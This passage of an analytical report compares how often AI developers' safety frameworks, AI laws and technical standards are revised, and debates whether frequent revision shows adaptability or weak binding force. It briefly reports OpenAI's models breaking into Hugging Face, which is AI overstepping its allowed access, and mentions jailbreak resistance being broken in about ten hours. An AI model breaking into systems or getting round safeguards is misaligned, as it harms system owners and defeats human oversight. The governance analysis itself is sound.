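Baron and colleagues also compared standards that included essential patents, which anyone using the standard would infringe, with similar standards that did not. Standards bodies upgraded the patented standards 350 times, compared with the 192 predicted from the comparison group's rate. But they replaced them with something fundamentally different only 21 times, compared with a predicted 42. A possible explanation is that patent owners had a reason to keep improving a standard that earned them money and to resist a rival one, though the patented standards may also have been more important in ways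 the comparison missed. If the patent owners' incentives do explain the results, a standard can change often and still be hard to replace. In the published version, Baron, Pohlmann and Blind (2016) add that the difference in how often the standards changed was especially large when a few firms owned the patents.

### Changes between editions

Standards bodies can also change part of a standard without republishing it, as NSAI (2020), the Irish standards body, explains. The main methods differ in how much they can change and who has to agree:

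- A corrigendum fixes an error or ambiguity that crept in during drafting or printing. At ISO, the committee's leaders can confirm the error without a full ballot.
- An amendment adds or alters technical requirements. At ISO it needs the same majorities as a full standard, and after two amendments the committee normally has to produce a new edition.
- A tentative interim amendment is an urgent change to a code of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the National Electrical Code. Three-quarters of the technical committee's voting members must agree both that the change has technical merit and that it is an emergency. The public can comment, and the NFPA's Standards Council decides whether to issue it. The amendment lasts until the next edition, when the committee reconsiders it under the full procedure.

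Under these rules, most of the re-uploads that Zhu found under an unchanged label would be corrigenda, each with its own date. Meta's changes to its framework's scope and to its condition for withholding a model would need an amendment and a vote. The NFPA's emergency procedure would probably be too slow for some AI incidents, but it requires a company to persuade its competitors and customers that the change cannot wait.

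### AI standards

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first framework. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, but contains no capability thresholds for frontier models. Its first review is due by December 2028.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance from a government agency, and no committee of national bodies voted on it. NIST planned a formal review by 2028. In July 2024 it published a companion document on generative AI without changing version 1.0. If version 1.0 is still current, NIST has not revised the framework in almost four years.

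NIST may revise its AI Risk Management Framework for political reasons before it revises it in light of experience. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An ISO committee would need a 75% vote to make a comparable change.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the European standards for the AI Act. The European Commission had asked them in May 2023 to write standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A draft on quality management was the first to reach public comment, on 30 October 2025. That month the two bodies also agreed to let delayed drafts go straight to publication after a successful first ballot, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

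The standards were still not ready in July 2026, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* describes further attempts to save time, including earlier coordination, better drafting tools and new types of document for fields where full standards take longer.

Once the Commission lists one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, not frontier models. For frontier models, the Code of Practice serves in place of a European standard until one exists. A standard could give outsiders more say in the rules, but judging by this record, it would take years to write, and CEN's schedule would not require a review for another five years.

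### When a law adopts a standard

A government can make a standard binding by citing it in a law or regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. This saves regulators from writing the technical detail themselves. In US federal regulations, the citation covers only the edition the agency names. If the standards body publishes a new edition, the old one remains binding until the agency amends its rule, usually through notice and comment. This restriction stops a private committee from changing people's legal duties without the government's agreement.

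OSHA has done this with the American standard for protective eyewear, Z87.1. Its first rule cited the 1968 edition, and it has updated the citation three times:

| OSHA's rule | Newest edition the rule accepted | Newest edition published by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1968 | 1968 |
| April 1994 | 1989 | 1989 |
| September 2009 | 2003 | 2003 |
| March 2016 | 2010 | 2015 |

The 1968 edition of the standard stayed in OSHA's rule until 1994, although new editions had come out in 1979 and 1989. OSHA took about six years to accept each of the 2003 and 2010 editions. By the time it accepted the 2010 edition, the 2015 edition had replaced it, and another followed in 2020. OSHA's rule still did not list either of these later editions in 2025.

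Employers didn't have to buy obsolete goggles, because OSHA also accepts eyewear that they can show is at least as effective. But employers who follow the newer standard bear the burden of proof, and others can keep following the older one. The gap is much longer for some equipment. OSHA's 1971 rule on forklift trucks cites a 1969 design standard, and the agency did not propose a replacement until February 2022.

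A new edition of the National Electrical Code comes out every three years, but US states and cities decide separately when to adopt one, so several editions are in force in different places at once.

Companies and customers can also keep an old standard in use without any law. *A Study about the Knowledge and Use of Requirements Engineering Standards* (2021) surveyed software practitioners and found that many still used standards that newer ones had officially replaced, such as ISO/IEC 9126, which ISO withdrew in 2011. Among its users, 47.1% said one reason they used it was that a regulator, a customer or their own organisation had imposed it, compared with an average of 33.5% across the standards in the survey. The study also suggests less troubling explanations; for example, some practitioners may have preferred another retired standard, IEEE 830, because it was shorter than its replacement.

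Legislators can avoid freezing a standard in law by citing its latest version instead of a particular edition. Colorado did this in its original AI Act, which accepted risk management programmes based on "the latest version" of NIST's framework. Texas gives companies a legal defence if they substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's companion document on generative AI. Neither reference can go out of date, but if NIST loosened its guidance for political reasons, the Texas defence would cover companies that met only the looser version.

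California's SB 53 also requires companies to follow the latest version of a document, in this case their own framework. Unlike the 1968 eyewear standard, an early framework therefore cannot stay in force after the company replaces it, but the company can reduce its legal duty by weakening the framework.

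## The revision rates side by side

The table below covers each document up to 5 December 2026. For laws, the period starts on the day they were signed. The longest gap between revisions can be the current one, as with OpenAI's 1.6 years since version 2. Minimum notice is the shortest time a new text must be public before it can take effect.

| Document | First version | Revisions | Years | Revisions a year | Longest gap (years) | Since last revision (years) | Who must agree | Minimum notice |
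|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sept 2023 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | Company board | None |
| xAI | Feb 2025 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | The company | None |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Unnamed company bodies | None |
| OpenAI | Dec 2023 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Chief executive or delegate | None |
| Eight other developers, combined | June 2024 to Feb 2025 | 3 | 15.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 to 2.4 | Each company | None |
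| RAISE Act (New York) | Dec 2025 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Legislature and governor | 3 days, which the governor can waive |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | Legislature and governor | About 3 days |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 | European Parliament and Council | 8 weeks, except in urgent cases |
| SB 53 (California) | Sept 2025 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | – | Legislature and governor | 72 hours, except in emergencies |
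| US drug review fees | 1992 | 6 | 34 | 0.18 | 5 | 4 | Congress and president | None fixed |
| OSHA's eyewear rule | 1971 | 3 | 55 | 0.05 | 23 | 11 | OSHA, subject to the courts | Usually 30 days |
| Three US pollution and chemicals laws, combined (major rewrites only) | 1970 to 1976 | 5 | 158 | 0.03 | 40 | 10 to 36 | Congress and president | None fixed |
| National Electrical Code | – | One every 3 years | – | 0.33 | 3 | Under 3 | Committee and NFPA members | Months of public comment |
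| ISO/IEC 42001 | Dec 2023 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | – | 75% of voting members | 12-week ballot |
| NIST's AI framework | Jan 2023 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 | – | NIST | None fixed |

The rows for xAI, Google DeepMind, the eight other developers, SB 53, OSHA, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST are based on the assumption that nothing has changed since the last recorded version.

The guaranteed notice for a law can be short. California's legislature only has to publish a bill's final text 72 hours before the last vote, though the public usually sees a bill for much longer.

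### How precise the rates are

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, 1,173 days (3.21 years) before the cut-off. It made eight revisions in that time, or about 2.5 a year.

When a company has made few revisions, one more can change its rate considerably. OpenAI's rate would have doubled to 0.67 if it had finished the rewrite reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) by the cut-off. Google DeepMind's rate is probably 1.2, but it is 1.6 if Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) described a new version. On 23 September, that article reported the company's tracked tiers and higher security level as news, but both were already in version 3.1, from April, so it was probably late coverage.

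Even a correct count leaves the underlying rate uncertain. An exact Poisson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. It assumes that revisions occur independently and at a constant average rate.

The interval's lower limit is the rate at which Anthropic would have had only a 2.5% chance of making eight or more revisions. That happens when the expected number is 3.45. The upper limit is the rate at which it would have had only a 2.5% chance of making eight or fewer, which happens when the expected number is 15.76. Dividing both by the 3.21 years gives:

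3.45 / 3.21 = 1.1 revisions a year

15.76 / 3.21 = 4.9 revisions a year

OpenAI revised its framework once in 2.97 years. The expected number of revisions over that period ranges from 0.025 to 5.57, or from 0.01 to 1.9 a year. The yearly interval is 0.2 to 3.4 for Google DeepMind and 0.6 to 5.6 for xAI.

There is fairly weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI revise their frameworks at different rates, even though their intervals overlap. If the rates were the same, the companies' nine revisions would split at least as unevenly as eight to one only about 4% of the time. The evidence is weak because this comparison is between the most and least active of the four companies with their own rows. The data are not enough to rank Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

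### Why clustering matters

The Poisson calculation assumes that each revision is independent of the others, but Anthropic's versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4 partly corrected version 3.0.

Anthropic's eight revisions could be counted as two episodes, versions 2.0 to 2.2 and versions 3.0 to 3.4. Two episodes in 3.21 years give an interval of 0.08 to 2.2 episodes a year. At an average of four revisions per episode, that is 0.3 to 9.0 revisions a year, compared with 1.1 to 4.9 when the revisions are treated as independent. This rough calculation leaves out the uncertainty about how many revisions an episode contains, but it shows that the Poisson interval is probably much too narrow if one revision tends to cause another.

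The dates of Anthropic's revisions alone do not show that the revisions cluster. The standard deviation of its eight revision intervals is about 1.1 times their mean, close to the ratio of about 1 that independent revisions would give. The reasons Anthropic gave for the revisions are better evidence of clustering.

Google DeepMind may break the assumption in the opposite way, because its revisions are much more evenly spaced than chance would usually produce. If it revises on a schedule, the Poisson interval is too wide, and the company's rate is probably close to 1.2.

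### Counting only major rewrites

One way to exclude small revisions is to count only those that changed more than half of the existing commitments, using the shares calculated from Zhu's data. This leaves seven of the 19 revisions: Anthropic's versions 2.0 and 3.0, xAI's of August 2025 and June 2026, Google DeepMind's version 3.0, OpenAI's version 2 and Naver's version 2.0.

Nobody has compared the AI laws commitment by commitment, so deciding which of their amendments are major takes more judgement. Colorado's 2026 act and New York's amendment count as major here because both replaced much of the original text. The EU's omnibus does not, because it mostly moved dates and adjusted particular duties.

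| | All revisions a year (95% interval) | Major rewrites | Major rewrites a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.2 (0.6 to 5.6) | 2 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 2.5 (1.1 to 4.9) | 2 | 0.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.2 (0.2 to 3.4) | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 (0.01 to 1.9) | 1 | 0.3 |
| All twelve developers | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) | 7 | 0.3 |
| Four AI laws | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.4) | 2 | 0.3 |
| Three US pollution and chemicals laws | – | 5 | 0.03 |

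Anthropic revises its policy about 4.5 times as often as legislatures amend the four AI laws, but the ratio falls to 2.2 when only major rewrites are counted. The average rate for all twelve developers is only 1.3 times the rate for the AI laws, and that difference disappears when only major rewrites are counted.

Even when only major rewrites are counted, Anthropic's revision rate is 20 times that of the three older pollution and chemicals laws, and the average developer's is eight times. Counting all of Anthropic's revisions raises its ratio to 79, but that figure is misleading because the rate for the laws still includes only major rewrites.

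The cut-off of half the commitments is arbitrary, and several cases are close or disputed. Meta's version 2 falls just short, at 49%. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 might qualify, but Zhu did not trace it. Counting both would raise the average for all twelve developers from 0.27 to 0.34 a year.

Other readers have used different thresholds for a major rewrite. GovAI calls Anthropic's version 3.0 a substantial update but notes that versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept the main elements of the original. On that reading, Anthropic would have one major rewrite and a rate of 0.3. Constantin says most of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023, which would mean that version 2 was not a rewrite. That view is hard to reconcile with the number of original commitments that OpenAI changed in 2025.

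### What distorts the comparison

The frameworks are at most 3.2 years old, while the American pollution and chemicals laws are at least 50. This difference might affect the comparison if new documents need more corrections, but so far the frameworks have not been revised more often in their first year than later. Developers other than Anthropic made about 0.45 revisions a year during their frameworks' first year and 0.49 a year afterwards. Anthropic made no revisions in its first year and eight later.

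Congress did not rewrite the three older laws often in their early years either. It first rewrote the Clean Air Act after seven years, the Safe Drinking Water Act after 12 and the Toxic Substances Control Act after 40. If Congress had rewritten these laws as often as the average developer rewrites its framework, there would have been about a 9% chance that none would have been rewritten in its first three years. The frameworks' youth therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between their revision rate and that of older statutes.

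Length affects revision rates because a longer document has more provisions that may need changing. If each provision had a 1% chance of needing a change in a given year, a document with 20 provisions would need at least one change in 18% of years, and a document with 200 would need at least one in 87%. Zhu found 73 commitments in the first version of Anthropic's policy and 17 in Naver's, while the EU adopted its AI Act with 113 articles. Adjusting for length would tend to widen the gap between frameworks and laws, since the laws are often longer and still change less frequently.

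But institutions also differ in how they group their changes. Each edition of the National Electrical Code contains three years of changes, whereas Anthropic issued four small revisions within 134 days of version 3.0. On a three-year cycle, Anthropic would have made only one revision by December 2026, even if it had changed the same commitments.

A framework also governs only one company, while a law can govern a whole industry. The average developer revises its framework about once every 17 months, but an outside evaluator who follows all twelve frameworks has had a new version to read every 62 days on average since September 2023, and every 34 days in 2026. A single law covering all twelve companies would give that evaluator one text to follow. The company average is more useful for judging how stable a particular developer's promises are, and the combined figure for judging the stability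 of the industry's voluntary rules.

Rules also change outside the main document, through delegated rules, court decisions, and companies' companion documents and blog posts. Anthropic revised its policy eight times and its separate compliance framework three times, and Zhu lists a revised version of its procedure for reporting violations of the policy. Anthropic has also updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap at least three times. In April 2026, it replaced a goal of launching ambitious research projects with more detailed goals for the projects it had started. Zhu records another version from July, and Anthropic removed a completed goal in October.

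Together, these make 15 revisions, or 4.7 a year, nearly double the rate for the policy alone. OpenAI's rate would rise by an even larger proportion if its later posts about safeguards counted. Nobody has made a similar count for the AI laws that includes all official guidance, so it is unclear whether the omission biases the comparison towards the frameworks or the laws.

Finally, AI changes much faster than most of what older laws and standards cover. Anthropic illustrates a normal year with ninefold growth in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute would grow about 11-fold during Anthropic's longest gap between revisions and 37-fold during OpenAI's current one. It would grow 729-fold in the 36 months that ISO allows a working group to revise a standard. A higher revision rate for AI frameworks may therefore only mean that AI companies have more changes to keep up with.

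### The fairest comparison

All twelve frameworks and the four AI laws have almost the same revision rate, at about 0.3 major rewrites a year. This is the fairest comparison because both groups deal with the same fast-moving technology and neither has a document more than four years old, so age and technical change can't explain much of any difference. Including all twelve developers also avoids judging voluntary frameworks by the three companies that revise most.

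That result is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the AI laws' rate of major rewrites is about 0.03 to 1.0 a year. One of their two rewrites was New York's, which the governor and legislators had agreed on before she signed the original law, and leaving it out halves the rate. Colorado's law also has little to do with catastrophic risk. Adding ISO/IEC 42001 to the laws gives 0.2 major rewrites a year, still fairly close to the frameworks' 0.3.

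Among older instruments, federal regulations are a better comparison than famous statutes because Wagner and colleagues counted all revisions to the rules they traced. The average developer revises its framework 0.7 times a year, about three to six times the rate of 0.13 to 0.25 estimated from their data. If the assumed ages of the rules are right, this gap is real, but it is far smaller than the gap between Anthropic and a statute that Congress rewrote once in 50 years.

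Frameworks and AI laws have been revised at similar rates, but this may not last. Legislators made most of their amendments before the affected duties took effect, when companies had not yet built procedures around them. Once companies have these procedures, they may resist changes that would make them useless, as industry groups did when OSHA tried to update its chemical limits. Developers have already revised frameworks that were in use, so the revision rate for frameworks is less likely to fall for this reason.

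## Whether frequent revision shows adaptability or weak binding force

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times in 3.2 years. Some people take this as a sign that the company is learning, and others that its promises do little to constrain it. Both views rest more on other assumptions than on the revision rate.

### The two arguments

The argument that revision shows adaptability has four steps:

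1. Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best, and AI is changing fast.
2. Some of the commitments a developer makes now will therefore turn out to be mistakes.
3. Keeping a mistaken commitment uses up effort that could have reduced risk in other ways.
4. The developer of a good framework will therefore revise it as it learns.

Decent evidence supports the first two steps. Anthropic found that its three-month deadline led to rushed tests, and xAI's reassuring assessment of its models' hacking abilities was out of date within six months. But even if good frameworks need revising, developers may revise bad ones just as often.

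The argument that the frameworks have little binding force runs like this:

1. A rule binds a developer only if it constrains the developer when it would prefer to act otherwise.
2. A developer is most likely to prefer otherwise when a commitment is about to delay an important model.
3. The developer can rewrite the commitment alone and without notice.
4. It can therefore rewrite the commitment just when keeping it would cost the most.

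This argument does not use the revision rate, so if it is sound, it applies as much to Amazon, which has never revised its framework, as to Anthropic. Its weakest step is the third, because a developer that is free to rewrite a commitment may still find it slow or embarrassing to do so. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it does not "seem remotely accurate" to say that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect. Anthropic then made four smaller revisions in 134 days, so the difficulty seems to apply mainly to large changes.

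Both arguments can be right about the same company. It might have a good reason for every revision and still have a framework that would not stop it from doing something it badly wanted to do.

The circumstances of a revision can matter much more than the number of revisions, as an example with invented proportions shows. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are evasive, and nine in ten of each group revise their frameworks every year. Learning that a developer revises every year then leaves the odds that it is evasive at 1 to 1. Now suppose one in ten careful developers, but five in ten evasive ones, loosen a threshold in the month before a model reaches it. Seeing a developer do this raises the odds that it is evasive to 5 to 1.

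### Research on constitutional amendments

Political scientists have studied a similar question about constitutions: whether countries amend them more often when the procedure is easy. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) reviews this research. In 1994, Donald Lutz examined the constitutions of the 50 US states and 32 countries. He found that amendment rates were higher for longer constitutions and lower where the procedure was harder. His equation combining length and difficulty predicted national rates fairly closely, but another researcher later failed to apply his measure of difficulty to other countries.

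Ginsburg and Melton reached a different conclusion in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). Across 790 current and former constitutions, none of their measures of the amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect. "Amendment culture", a country's shared view of whether amendments are desirable, predicted change better. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. For the United States, that was the Articles of Confederation, which the states never amended, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out.

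Tsebelis objects that the amendment rate of a country's previous constitution does not measure culture. If the old constitution's rules no longer apply, its amendment rate is irrelevant. If the country's history does matter, the measure is just an earlier value of the amendment rate that Ginsburg and Melton wanted to explain, and including it would make the amendment procedure look less important than it is. The data also include dictatorships, which may ignore their constitutions.

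A later study, *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, avoids part of this problem by using separate indices of national values. It covers up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries and finds higher amendment rates in countries that are more individualistic and more comfortable with uncertainty. Culture may therefore affect amendment rates, even if Ginsburg and Melton measured it badly.

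Tsebelis then tested the procedure's effect on how often constitutions are amended in 94 democracies, using an index that mainly adds up the share of votes an amendment needs at each stage. In Greece, for example, one parliament must approve an amendment by three-fifths and the next by a simple majority, so the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Scores ranged from 0.5 to 1.51. On average, countries amended their constitutions in about one year out of four. Countries with higher scores did so less often (standardised coefficient −0.335). In a regression with one predictor, a coefficient of this size means that the predictor accounts for about 11% of the variation (0.335²).

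The low share fits Tsebelis's theory that an easy procedure is necessary but not sufficient for frequent amendment. A country with a very difficult procedure can rarely amend its constitution, but a country with an easy one may amend it every year or never, depending on whether anyone wants to. The relationship between difficulty and frequency was also clearer for the amendments that experts on each country rated most significant.

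Safety frameworks fit this pattern well. All twelve are easy to change, and their revision rates range from zero to 2.5 a year. If a board vote counted like a vote in parliament, Anthropic's policy would score 0.5 on Tsebelis's index, the same as the most flexible constitutions in the sample. OpenAI's framework would score zero, because the chief executive can change it without a vote, yet it has been revised far less often than Anthropic's policy.

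Tsebelis's results therefore only partly support inferring a document's binding force from how often it is revised. Frequent revision is good evidence that a document is easy to change, but infrequent revision is poor evidence that it is hard to change. The frameworks' own amendment rules already show that they are easy to change.

Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture also fits Anthropic and OpenAI, if the latest complete rewrite of each company's framework counts as a new constitution. Anthropic revised its earlier design three times in 2.4 years, or 1.2 times a year, and has revised version 3.0 four times in 0.8 years, or 5.1 times a year. OpenAI never revised its Beta before replacing it and has never revised version 2. Two companies prove little, and Tsebelis's objection applies here too, because Anthropic's history of frequent revision does not explain why it revises often.

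Constitutions differ from company frameworks in who controls and enforces the text, which matters more than how often it is revised. Alabama amended its 1901 constitution more than 900 times before replacing it with a reorganised text in 2022, about three times the rate at which Anthropic has revised its framework. Many of the amendments concerned a single county. The constitution still bound the state's government throughout, because legislators could not change it without a popular vote and judges could strike down laws that conflicted with it.

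### Evidence that separates the two readings

Five kinds of evidence say more than the revision rate about whether a framework still binds its developer:

| Evidence | Fits a framework that adapts and still binds | Fits a framework that does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Commitments become tighter as well as looser | Costly commitments become looser |
| Timing | Changes follow new evidence | A threshold moves just before a model reaches it |
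| Notice | Outsiders see the new text before it applies | The new text applies on the day it appears |
| Outside consent | Somebody outside the company can block a change | The company decides alone |
| Cost of breach | Breaking a promise costs more than keeping it | Breaking a promise costs little |

Of the changes developers have made to existing commitments, 75% weakened them. On Zhu's counts, the share is 94% for OpenAI, 88% for Anthropic, 65% for xAI and 58% for Google DeepMind. Developers who were honestly learning from experience could show the same pattern if their first versions promised too much. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, now thinks the early proposals were based on overestimates of how much capability tests would reveal and how cautious governments would be. The direction of change is therefore only moderate evidence of weak binding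 force.

Timing is more informative, though it has a similar problem. Developers often discover that a threshold is badly written when they first try to apply it, so honest corrections will also cluster around the time a model approaches the threshold. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard at most 17 days before activating it. xAI removed cybersecurity thresholds the month after Grok 4 exceeded them. By contrast, OpenAI kept its Critical cyber threshold and delayed work on Astra. This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary framework can constrain its developer, although the Hugging Face incident may also have contributed.

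Anthropic last redefined its automated research threshold on 8 July 2026, making it harder to meet. It warned investors 117 days later that it might imminently meet the new definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this redefinition and the new threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report, so readers can see that the definitions changed between the two assessments. Anthropic could remove most of the remaining suspicion by stating whether each model would have crossed the old threshold.

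None of the twelve developers guarantees advance notice of changes to its framework or needs an outsider's consent to make them. The lack of guaranteed notice is probably less serious than the lack of a consent requirement. The FAA can issue an emergency airworthiness directive without advance notice, and the directive still binds airlines because they don't write it.

The cost of breaking a voluntary commitment is hard to observe from outside, but Karnofsky gives some evidence from inside Anthropic. Making models resistant to jailbreaks required work from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of resistance without something like the policy. The policy worked by making the goal public, so that colleagues pushed back against anyone who put it at risk. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Oliver Habryka,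 who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned the achievement in a comment on Karnofsky's post, estimating that about ten hours of work would still break any model's safeguards.

Karnofsky also describes enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Nobody would have felt it if the policy had no force. But the policy put pressure on the risk assessments as well as the safeguards, and Anthropic removed the commitment to pause or slow down before any model triggered it.

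### The debate over version 3.0

Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a response to ambiguous tests, a hostile political climate and safeguards that no company could build alone. Karnofsky puts less weight on politics, which had been unfavourable for some time, and more on flaws in the original design. He argues that a company that makes commitments years in advance may be bound to ones that do little for safety. Its staff may then follow the letter of the rule, neglect more useful work, or turn against safety rules in general. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

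Karnofsky would also have proposed a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if it had been clear that people would see loosening it later as dishonourable. Treating every revision as a betrayal therefore has a real drawback, because a developer that expects to be unable to retreat will promise less. Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" but not hard to change every policy. Under Anthropic's procedure, however, the company decides which reasons are bad.

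The earlier promise to pause was already weaker than it looked, because the policy's first two versions both contained an escape clause, according to GovAI. The first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though the company would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

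Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under version 3.0, it begins with more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it had to pause, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third option, dropping the promise openly and introducing other measures, because it was honest about the company's limits.

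They still objected that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a Risk Report will attract less attention than a pause would. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it releases very capable models. And they argued that if no company can solve the problem alone, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

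Critics mainly object to what people at Anthropic had said about the policy. Habryka recalls employees claiming more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and some of them saying that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state hackers. Habryka told them that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Version 3.0 did move the requirement to the recommendations for the whole industry. His prediction was good, but it rested on the same judgement about feasibility that Karnofsky gives as a reason for the change, so it does not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith.

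Mowshowitz collects this and other evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this had not read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger maintained that the remark meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Ruben Bloom saw a pattern, since Anthropic employees had told Bloom in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and, when it did, had pointed to the policy as the reason to trust it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote that he had never had any faith in the policy.

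The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz prefers an early, open change to a quiet one just before a release. The AI researcher known as davidad went further and argued that racing had become the right strategy by 2026 because a multilateral agreement was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic admitted that the company had mispredicted the political environment, but thought the new commitments still carried some weight because outsiders could verify more of them.

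The text of the policy favours Anthropic, because every version allowed revision and the escape clause was public. But the critics have a stronger case about the impression that employees gave. People may have chosen to work for Anthropic, or to criticise it less, because they believed the promise to pause. Even if a company is right to drop a promise, it can still deserve less trust when it makes another. Mowshowitz therefore treats what remains of the policy as statements of intent rather than commitments.

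The argument resumed on 19 October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of a draft AI bill the company had written. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his nine complaints. One was that version 3.0 had abandoned the promise to slow down or stop when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risks. Another was that Anthropic had been the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, which contained no binding rules on the internal use of models. Most of the others concerned Anthropic's spending on faster AI research and its dealings with the US government.

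Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied two days later. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled some matters on Calvin's list better, but defended both the revised policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money in the previous year. According to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei estimated that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

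Most of that delay came after version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. On 30 November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports. These decisions count against the prediction that Anthropic would stop making sacrifices once it dropped the promise. But no rule in the policy clearly required either decision, so they do not show that the policy has binding force. They are evidence about the company's current leaders, who could decide differently next time.

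In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The latest pause had lasted five days by 5 December, so it is too early to say whether it qualifies.

Amodei no longer relies on voluntary restraint alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. These laws would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps in this direction, which Amodei hopes to "formalize over time". The proposals partly answer GovAI's objection that Anthropic should do more to promote regulation, and they are consistent with the critics' view that a company's own policy is not enough.

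### What revision rates say about lock-in

Frequent rewriting is good evidence that a framework's wording is not locked in. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver have each changed more than half of their existing commitments in a single revision. The five frameworks with no revisions are weaker evidence either way.

A framework can be revised often while a more important part of it remains hard to change. While Karnofsky spent a year trying to replace the central design of Anthropic's policy, the company issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, which kept that design. Karnofsky had not expected outsiders and employees to treat the commitments as so firm that Anthropic would find them "very difficult to iterate on". Congress likewise kept amending the Toxic Substances Control Act without fixing its main provision, but Congress took 40 years to fix the problem and Anthropic took one.

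Crises may break this kind of lock-in. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) finds that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. OpenAI likewise had left its framework unchanged for 16 months before it announced its rewrite, the month after its models broke into Hugging Face.

The structure of capability thresholds and matching safeguards has lasted longer than most of the wording. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all kept thresholds when they rewrote their frameworks. Whether this is lock-in depends on whether people know of a better design. Karnofsky prefers one closer to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, where a company has some freedom in how it argues that its product is safe. The structure is changing slowly. Anthropic has put part of this approach into its recommendations for the industry, although its thresholds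 still determine when a developer must make the argument.

GovAI's reviewers do not expect current frameworks to remain adequate, and they welcome Anthropic's continuing changes because the industry "shouldn't settle prematurely on a specific approach". Karnofsky also wants people to treat the policies as works in progress. Singer and colleagues have a similar concern about governments settling too early.

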